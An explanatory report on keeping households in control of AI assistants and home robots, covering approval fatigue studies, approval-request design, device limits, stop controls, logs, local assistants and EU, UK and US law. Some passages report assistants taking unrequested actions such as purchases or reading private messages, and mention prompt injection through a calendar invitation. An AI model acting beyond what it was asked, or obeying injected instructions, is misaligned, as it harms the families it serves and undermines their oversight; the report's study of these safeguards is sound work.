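Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

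Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, so poor results from people supported its case. The testers also had little to lose, because the files weren't theirs. A parent who reads "Unlock the front door?" at midnight has much more at stake and a simpler question to answer. The decline during a session is still worrying, because a household assistant that asked 40 times a day would pass 50 requests on its second day. It is unclear whether a night's sleep would restore people's attention.

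In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This may be reasonable, since most of the commands are harmless. If only 2% of an assistant's actions are wrong, someone who always says yes is right 98% of the time and rarely benefits from reading more carefully. But users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, though this may be because they want something different, not because they have noticed a danger. Even so, people might think more about a single request to approve a whole bedtime routine than about four separate requests for lights, locks, heating and the alarm.

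In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people over seven months as they repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in real work. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments per review fell by 22% from people's first reviews to their latest. Approvals of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust, but the drop in comments is consistent with people checking less.

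*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that participants sometimes chose to check less to save effort, and sometimes didn't notice at the time that they were checking less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31 reports, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Because these are reports of problems, they don't show what share of all users let agents act without asking.

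Yan's experiment is closer to family life. In it, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what participants had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve each action. For a second group, a model allowed routine actions and referred the rest to the participants. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

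Participants who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, compared with 53.9% in the group with the model and 39.6% in the group with standing rules. The rules gave so little protection largely because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. The few "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions without anyone having to pay attention.

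This result complicates the case for asking less often, because the participants who answered 18 questions were more careful than those who answered 10 or 11. People with standing rules may have assumed that anything that still reached them had already passed a check. The sessions also averaged only 11 minutes, probably too short for much fatigue to develop. The evidence is weaker still because Yan added participants to the group with rules without assigning them at random, and because many people would welcome some of the unrequested actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

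### Questions that show the consequences

A person can read an agent's question carefully and still miss the danger if the question leaves out the important fact. Suppose a family tells an agent never to reveal when the house will be empty. The agent copies the holiday dates from the calendar into a note about watering the plants, then asks, "Send the note to the gardener?" The gardener is an approved contact and the note sounds harmless, so most people would say yes.

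In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested ways of presenting such requests. Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each made 12 decisions about tasks involving email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Typical time to decide |
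|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information helped a good deal, but the benefit of organising it better is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the last two versions could plausibly range from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. For the gardener's note, the best version would quote the family's restriction and state that the note contains the holiday dates.

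More detailed questions from the assistant also take longer to answer. At 33 seconds each, 40 questions a day would take 22 minutes, while two would take about one minute. A family might accept detailed questions about a few risky actions, but probably not about routine ones such as switching on a lamp.

A household could test whether anyone still reads the assistant's requests for approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. A home assistant could occasionally ask to unlock the door at 3 a.m., leave it locked whatever the answer, and tell anyone who said yes that it was a test. These tests would have to be rare, and the family would have to agree to them beforehand, or people would reasonably stop trusting the assistant.

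### Limits inside the device

An independent limit, such as a heater's thermal cut-out, works without anyone watching it. A restrictor that lets a window open only a few centimetres would have made the calendar attack on Gemini far less useful to a burglar. Purchases can be limited in the same way. If an agent can pay only with a prepaid card holding £50, the card issuer will refuse anything above that.

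A limit is independent only if the assistant can't change it. For example, a maximum temperature set in an app isn't independent if the assistant can change the app's settings.

Each limit also covers only one kind of harm. A cut-out can prevent a heater from overheating, but it can't detect a plastic tray left in an oven running at a normal temperature. The £50 card would still allow £50 of unwanted purchases. Limits can also wear out, and a family may not discover a broken one until they need it.

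### A year of mistakes, with assumed numbers

Approval and an independent limit can work together. Suppose an assistant takes 40 actions a day, two of them high-risk, and 2% of all its actions are wrong. It then takes 730 high-risk actions a year, about 15 of them wrong.

| Safeguards | Questions a day | Wrong high-risk actions a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.6 |
| Asks about everything; a tired person catches half the errors | 40 | 7.3 |
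| Asks only about high-risk actions; the person catches 90% | 2 | 1.5 |
| The same, plus an independent limit that stops 95% of the remaining errors | 2 | 0.07, or one in about 14 years |

All of these rates are assumptions, and 90% looks optimistic. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study refused about 76% of unsafe requests with the best version of the question. At that rate, 3.5 errors a year would remain before the limit is applied. If users refused 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, 12.6 errors would remain. Neither figure is a forecast for a home, where the questions would be different and usually simpler.

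The calculation also assumes that the assistant always recognises a high-risk action. If it missed 14% of them, as Yan's sorting software did with forbidden tools, about two errors a year would happen without the assistant asking the person first. Adding the errors that the person overlooks brings the total to 3.3 a year, more than twice as many as in the table.

The figure of one error in 14 years assumes that the limit is as likely to stop the errors people miss as any others. In practice, the same cause can defeat both safeguards. A broken sensor that reports a cold room could mislead the assistant, the person who approves the heating and a limit that relies on the same sensor. An attacker would also try to make a harmful request look ordinary.

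Some errors have no limit to stop them. If half of the 1.5 remaining errors involved things like door locks and messages, which a thermal cut-out can't affect, a serious error would happen about every 16 months instead of every 14 years. Families should therefore work out which of their risky actions have a limit before relying on the total.

### Stop buttons and microphone switches

A stop control lets people halt an assistant that has already started doing something wrong. The researcher whose messages were disappearing needed one that worked even if the agent didn't follow instructions. For an agent on a company's servers, such a control is a button that cancels its access to every account at once.

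A robot needs a stop button that works without the internet, as the accident in Beijing suggested. Cutting the power isn't always safe, because a two-legged robot can fall on someone nearby. A better stop button would make the robot release its grip gently and lower itself to the floor, with a power cut as the last resort. The button also has to be within reach. Someone in a wheelchair or pinned against a counter may not be able to press a button on the robot's back, so a separate remote control would help.

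A switch that physically disconnects the microphone prevents unwanted listening more dependably than a mute setting in software, which a fault or an intruder could change. But while the microphone is off, nobody can use voice commands to stop the assistant or call for help after a fall. People who rely on a speaker for emergencies need another way to call.

### Logs and ways to undo an action

A log lets people find mistakes nobody saw happen. It should record what the devices did, because an assistant's own summary may repeat the mistake. Hossain and colleagues built such a recorder, which logs each action the agent takes, the action's effects, and which files the agent used to make other files. If information is missing, the recorder marks the result as unknown rather than safe.

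The record can also help prevent harm. Hossain and colleagues used it to check actions before they happened and detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they let it block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The tests used office tasks, but a similar check could stop the gardener's note before anyone had to judge it.

Undo works best when designers plan for it. An assistant can keep a copy of a deleted file, or wait ten minutes before sending a message, so that somebody can still reverse the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether an action can be undone. This would help people save their attention for actions that are harder to undo, such as making purchases and unlocking doors.

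A complete log also creates a danger, because a controlling account holder can use it to watch a partner. The assistant could instead record that someone unlocked the door, without naming the person or storing their words, and delete the entry after a few weeks. That would make some mistakes harder to trace, but most families don't need to know who turned on a light months ago.

### A say for every adult

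Separate accounts give each adult their own login and let them view the log and stop the assistant. They help most against the abuses that happen when one person controls all the settings.

A sensible design would make it easier to restrict the assistant than to expand its access. Any adult could stop an action or cancel a camera's access, but adding a camera or giving the assistant control of a lock would require every adult's consent. The assistant could also notify everyone when the settings change, so that nobody loses access to the front door without being told.

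When household members share control of an assistant, an abusive partner could still demand the other person's password or pressure her into agreeing. If the assistant is easy to stop, he could also turn off an alarm that protects her, so a few safety functions need different treatment. A grandmother with dementia may be unable to give meaningful consent. Joint control is therefore likely to help ordinary couples more than people who are afraid of someone at home, and it can't replace a way to reset the locks when an abuser has moved out.

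### An assistant that runs at home

If a computer in the house does the processing, recordings needn't go to a company, and the assistant can keep working when the internet fails. Lim, Li and Stein (2026), in *AdaHome*, tested such an assistant on the kind of computer that costs about £200 to £300.

AdaHome sorts each command into one of three types. "Turn on bedroom light" is direct. "The room is too hot" is indirect, because it implies an action. "I want to relax" is ambiguous, because people relax in different ways. For ambiguous commands, AdaHome shows its plan and waits for the person to approve or correct it.

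Lim and colleagues tested the assistant with 90 commands in a simulated home with 12 devices. It carried out 86.7% of the direct commands exactly. Its other attempts left something undone, but it never turned on a device that nobody had asked for. Direct commands took an average of 10.5 seconds.

The sorting was right only 75.6% of the time. Lim and colleagues say such errors mostly affect speed, or whether the assistant asks for confirmation, and seldom make the action itself wrong. For human control, though, failing to ask for confirmation matters a lot. They also didn't test the confirmation step with real users, so it is unclear how often people would catch a bad plan.

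AdaHome learns from the answers, which should reduce the number of questions. When it gets a new request, it compares it with similar past ones. Each past request counts with a weight of

w = S³ × e^(−0.1t),

where S is its similarity to the new request, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical in meaning, and t is its age in days. The estimated probability that the person wants a device on is the combined weight of the times it was on, divided by the weight of all the similar requests.

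Suppose someone says "movie night". Yesterday they approved a plan that turned the heater on, but one and two weeks ago they chose to leave it off. If all three requests meant the same thing, their weights are 0.90, 0.50 and 0.25. The heater's probability is then 0.90 / 1.65, or about 55%, so yesterday's approval outweighs the two older decisions.

Learning from approvals makes approval fatigue worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness and pressure rather than preference. An assistant that learns from an approval given out of tiredness could repeat the mistake and then ask less often. It would be safer to let AdaHome learn about lamps and music but never about locks or heaters.

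Small local models are also worse than large ones at interpreting requests. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models*, gave GPT-4 and a small local model the same loosely worded request. GPT-4 chose a wide range of suitable devices, while the local model mentioned only the lights and the music player. Their own assistant, HomeLLaMA, works locally but can consult a larger model on a company's server if the user explicitly agrees. It disguises the request before sending it. But people frustrated with the local answers may start agreeing every time and lose some of the privacy they wanted.

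Running an assistant at home also takes work. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez write that free home-automation software requires so much technical knowledge that some people abandon it. If only one person in the family can repair the system, that person has a lot of control over everyone else.

Local processing doesn't help in a power cut or when the computer breaks, so every important device also needs a manual control. The lights need a wall switch, the door a key and the heating a dial that works without an app. A button would have helped the owners of internet-connected mattress covers who couldn't change the temperature in October 2025. People should try these controls occasionally so they don't forget where the key is.

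### Letting a remote worker in

When a robot is operated remotely, the household has to control the operator as well as the machine. 1X's rules for NEO, which include scheduled sessions, closed rooms and coloured rings, address the fear of a stranger looking around the house unannounced, but most of the evidence that they work comes from the company's own descriptions.

Keeping a robot out of a bedroom doesn't guarantee privacy there, because its camera can still see in from the hallway through an open door or by way of a mirror. Software that blurs people can also miss someone who is partly hidden. A physical cover over the camera is more dependable, but the robot can't do much housework while the camera is covered.

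The owner's consent doesn't cover everyone else in the home. A spoken announcement when an operator connects would alert people who can't see the rings, and a stop button on the robot would let a guest or a child end the session without the app. Each session should also appear in a log that every adult can read.

### What products do by default

Defaults matter because many people never change them. They also differ from one product to another.

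| Product | What happens by default | What the owner can change |
|---|---|---|
| Home Assistant | The maker says the voice assistant can reach no device until the owner allows it; some users report otherwise | Which devices each assistant can use |
| Claude Code on personal and team plans | An automatic check replaces approval of each action | Return to approving actions by hand |
| Alexa on Echo speakers | Recordings go to Amazon's servers | Have recordings deleted after processing |
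| NEO | An operator can connect only after the owner agrees | Which rooms are off limits |

Anthropic made the automatic check Claude Code's default for new sessions from 14 August 2026. On 22 October, it announced that most Claude apps on the same kinds of plan would follow a week later. Families who use these apps for errands will then start with an assistant that acts unless the check stops it. Anthropic's own figures support the change for programming, but the company hasn't shown that the check works as well for a grocery order or a message to a teacher.

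After the calendar attacks, Google added more confirmations before sensitive actions in Gemini. These give people a chance to catch mistakes, but they also mean more questions to answer. Before buying any assistant, a family would do well to find out what it can unlock, spend or send by default.

### Controls for common household actions

The table gives reasonable starting points for six kinds of action. A home with a toddler or someone who has dementia may need stricter ones.

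| Action | Suitable control |
|---|---|
| Lights | Let the assistant act alone, and keep the wall switches working |
| Heating | Let it act alone within a range fixed on the thermostat; require approval outside that range; fit heaters with a thermal cut-out |
| Oven | Let it turn the oven off; require approval from someone in the kitchen to turn it on; keep a cut-out and timer in the oven itself |
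| Door lock | Let it lock the door after an announcement; require an adult's approval to unlock it; keep a key that always works |
| Purchases | Require approval that shows the item, seller and price; use a card with a low limit; allow time to cancel |
| Medicine reminders | Let it give reminders, but not change a dose or time; alert a person about missed doses; keep a written schedule |

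## What law and safety standards require of makers

The controls described so far are mostly optional for makers. The European Union will soon make some of them compulsory, but most of the new duties start in 2027. In Germany, 42% of people wanted stricter smart-home law. Britain has a short list of security rules. The United States relies mainly on general consumer law and on lawsuits after somebody gets hurt.

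### Security duties in the European Union

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers nearly all products with software that connect to another device or a network, including any servers they need to work. Its list of "important" products, which face stricter checks before sale, includes home virtual assistants, smart door locks, security cameras, baby monitors and connected toys that talk or film.

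Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. From then on, wherever the maker's risk assessment shows that these duties are relevant, a new product must:

- start with secure settings, and let the user reset it to its original state;
- protect commands and settings from changes the user hasn't authorised;
- record security-related activity, such as access to data, unless the user opts out;
- let the user permanently erase all data and settings;
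- install security updates automatically by default, but let the user postpone them or turn this off.

Makers must fix security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, and tell buyers the month and year when support ends. Where technically feasible, they must also send security fixes separately from new features. People like the Echo owners who lost a privacy setting in March 2025 could then refuse a new feature without giving up security fixes. A maker that is closing down must warn its users beforehand but doesn't have to keep its servers running, so families with a Moxie robot would have been warned that it would stop working.

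According to NCSC Ireland's government page *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, since 11 September 2026 companies have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and also inform affected users. This reporting duty covers products sold before the Act, which are otherwise exempt unless the maker substantially modifies them after December 2027. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

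The Act gives its controls to "the user", which will usually mean whoever can open the settings. An account holder who spies on a partner could therefore use his right to turn off the security log. It is also unclear how far the protection of commands covers prompt injection, because a malicious calendar invitation arrives by a legitimate route and the assistant itself then issues the command.

### Robots as machines

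For robots, the European Union's *Machinery Regulation* matters more. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the Union's workplace-safety agency. Its preamble calls on makers to allow for consumers' inexperience with machines and recognises that newer machines can learn new actions.

Most machines must have an emergency stop. If a machine's behaviour evolves as it learns, its control system must keep it within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The maker must also ensure that the machine records safety-related decisions and that these records are kept for a year. The records are for the authorities, so this regulation gives a family no right to read them.

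A European Parliament summary lists six categories of equipment that need an outside assessment, including safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour can evolve. A robot that learned to fold towels wouldn't need an assessment on that ground if its collision protection stayed fixed. This gives makers a good reason to keep safety functions separate from the parts that learn.

The regulation excludes many electrical household appliances because other EU safety laws cover them. This exclusion probably applies to robot vacuums, but it is much less clear whether it applies to humanoids that do housework.

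### Manipulation and high-risk AI

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans AI that does this by exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty. A toy that used a child's attachment to stop the child from seeking help might be banned. An assistant that nudged a family towards a more expensive dishwasher probably wouldn't be, because the harm is too small. Even in a serious case, it would be hard to prove that the assistant had changed the person's decision.

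Two more bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They concern AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate material, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The same amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include human oversight and record-keeping. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Few household assistants are likely to count as high-risk. According to the preamble to the amendments, AI in such a regulated product is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product requires an outside assessment.

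The amendments also changed which law covers AI in machines. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* cites a concern that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation would overlap. The main high-risk requirements for machines will therefore move into the Machinery Regulation, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. Makers of home robots that count as machines will mostly have to follow that regulation.

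### Three security rules in Britain

British rules on connected products have applied since 29 April 2024. Makers can't give every device the same default password. They must publish a contact for reporting security flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The rules make it harder for strangers to break into devices, but they give the household no new way to see what an assistant did or to stop it. They also set no minimum period for updates, so a maker can legally promise updates for only a short time. A better password wouldn't have protected the DJI vacuums, because the flaw was on the company's servers.

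### Is there a coherent framework in the United States?

Home humanoids are subject to some regulation in the US, although the litigator who wrote on Mondaq about NEO's autonomy also claims that no coherent regulatory framework governs them.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek recalls of dangerous household products, and companies must promptly report defects that could create a substantial hazard. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which might include advertising a robot as autonomous while a worker steers it. The FTC also enforces the children's privacy rule behind the Alexa recordings case. Under that rule, companies must get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting data online from a child under 13. Since April 2026, they have also had to comply with an amended version that forbids keeping such data indefinitely.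 The litigator doubts that current technology can always meet the consent requirement, and a robot can hardly get consent from a parent of every child who comes to play.

State laws add duties that vary by state, and the litigator counts about 20 state privacy frameworks. In Illinois, a company needs written consent before it collects data such as face scans or voiceprints, and can owe $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. The law could protect a guest who never agreed to the robot's terms. In May 2026, journalists, podcasters and voice actors filed nine class actions under it against technology companies over voiceprints. The litigator expects the same reasoning to extend to robots that scan faces.

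New York has regulated AI companions since November 2025 and California since January 2026. Both states require companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's law exempts smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship with the user nor tend to provoke an emotional response. A speaker sold as a companion might lose that exemption. California is much stricter about toys and bans those with built-in chatbots.

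The litigator is therefore right about coherence. None of these laws specifically requires a humanoid to have a stop button, keep a log or pass a safety test before it goes on sale. But they do let regulators and courts act against a dangerous robot or a dishonest maker.

### The Cyber Trust Mark

The United States is also preparing a voluntary security label for connected household products, the Cyber Trust Mark. Its QR code would lead shoppers to information such as how long the maker promises security support and how to set up the product safely.

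The Cyber Trust Mark label has been slow to arrive. The programme was announced in July 2023, and its lead administrator, UL, withdrew in December 2025 (Legal 500, *FCC Moves To Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, 2026). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the programme, appointed the ioXt Alliance to replace UL in April 2026 but has yet to settle the security requirements and tests. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year* that Olivia Trusty, the commissioner in charge, hopes to see labels on products in 2027.

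Under the FCC's latest proposal, makers would have to renew a product's Cyber Trust Mark certification every three years. The agency is also considering more frequent checks for baby monitors, security cameras and children's products, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). The public can comment until 23 December. Renewal would be useful because a product that was secure when a family bought it may not stay secure. But makers could still sell assistants without the mark, and using it would not protect them from lawsuits.

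### Standards for robots that balance

ISO 13482, an international standard for personal care robots first published in 2014, gives engineers more specific guidance. It covers robots that do tasks such as fetching objects, help people move, or carry people, but not toys. It requires makers to identify hazards, eliminate the ones they can through design, add safeguards against the rest, and warn users about any danger that remains.

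The standard includes emergency and protective stops. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a button. A protective stop can happen automatically, for example when a sensor detects that someone is too close.

ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must actively balance and could fall if stopping them cut their power. It was still a working draft in 2025 and appears to be unfinished. Its title also limits it to industrial robots, so even a finished version wouldn't directly set requirements for humanoids in homes. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, though following one can help a maker show that it took reasonable care.

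Research has also concentrated on physical safety. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025, most of them about physical risks such as collisions and falls. Fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standards or ethical and social questions, and Sárosi found that safety standards lagged behind the technology. The number of papers on a risk doesn't show how dangerous it is, and makers may have done security work they haven't published. Still, the gap is worrying for homes, where a robot's camera may cause problems long before the robot physically injures anyone.

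### Which powers the rules protect

The table compares the rules that most directly affect control inside a home.

| Rule | Limiting the assistant | Seeing what it did | Stopping or undoing | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reset; choice over updates | Security log; warnings of attacks | Erasing stored data | Whoever manages the device |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Bounds on a learning robot's task and space | Safety records, for authorities | Emergency stop | People near the robot |
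| British security rules | No shared default password | None | None | The account holder |
| US children's privacy rule | Consent before data collection | Access to a child's data | Deletion of a child's data | Parents of children under 13 |

None of these rules guarantees the remaining power, the ability to direct the assistant. For example, an assistant that keeps turning on the wrong lamp may not break any safety law. The rules also don't require a separate login for every adult. The emergency stop comes closest to shared control because it needs no login.

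### A visitor's broken wrist

Liability law matters most when these controls fail. Suppose a family buys a humanoid robot in March 2027. In June, the maker sends an update that lets the robot walk faster in places where it has learned people rarely stand. A visitor steps out of the bathroom, the robot knocks her down, and she breaks her wrist.

In the EU, the visitor could rely on *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive. It covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The legal blog Inside Privacy predicts that it will increase the number of claims. She could claim against the robot's maker, and perhaps against the supplier of the walking software if that software made the robot defective. If the maker is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative in the EU can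 be liable too.

She would have to prove that the robot was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. A robot is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and the court must consider the effect of its ability to learn. Once she had shown that her claim was plausible, the court could order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as movement logs and details of the update. If the maker didn't, the court would presume a defect, though the maker could try to rebut this. The court could also presume a defect or a causal link if she had shown that it was likely but technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove.

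A maker can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but it couldn't use that defence here if its own update caused the defect. It could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although some member states may not allow this. Her own carelessness might reduce what the maker owed her, but her host's carelessness wouldn't.

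The directive compensates for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but an unwanted purchase by an agent wouldn't qualify by itself. The host might separately be liable under national negligence law.

In the United States, the visitor would sue under state law, and the details would depend on where she was hurt. The Mondaq litigator describes three possible claims against companies in the supply chain:

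- **Design defect:** the robot was unreasonably dangerous as designed. In many states, she would need to show that a safer design was feasible, such as a fixed speed limit indoors.
- **Manufacturing defect:** this particular robot differed from its intended design, perhaps because of a faulty sensor.
- **Failure to warn:** the maker gave inadequate warnings of a foreseeable danger, and a proper warning would probably have prevented the injury.

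For each claim, she would also have to prove that the problem caused her injury. She might sue the host for negligence too if, for example, the host had ignored an earlier near miss.

The litigator asks what counts as a robot's "design" when the robot keeps changing as it learns. The question is difficult, but it needn't defeat her claim, because she could challenge the maker's decision to let the robot speed up without a fixed limit, however its behaviour developed afterwards.

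Both cases would probably depend on records. The litigator says a claimant would need the robot's decision logs, its sensor data and the exact version of the AI model running at the time, plus experts to interpret them. US courts can order companies to hand over this evidence, but the process can be slow and expensive. In the EU, she would generally have three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable. The Machinery Regulation requires safety records to be kept for only one year, so she should ask the maker to preserve them straight away.
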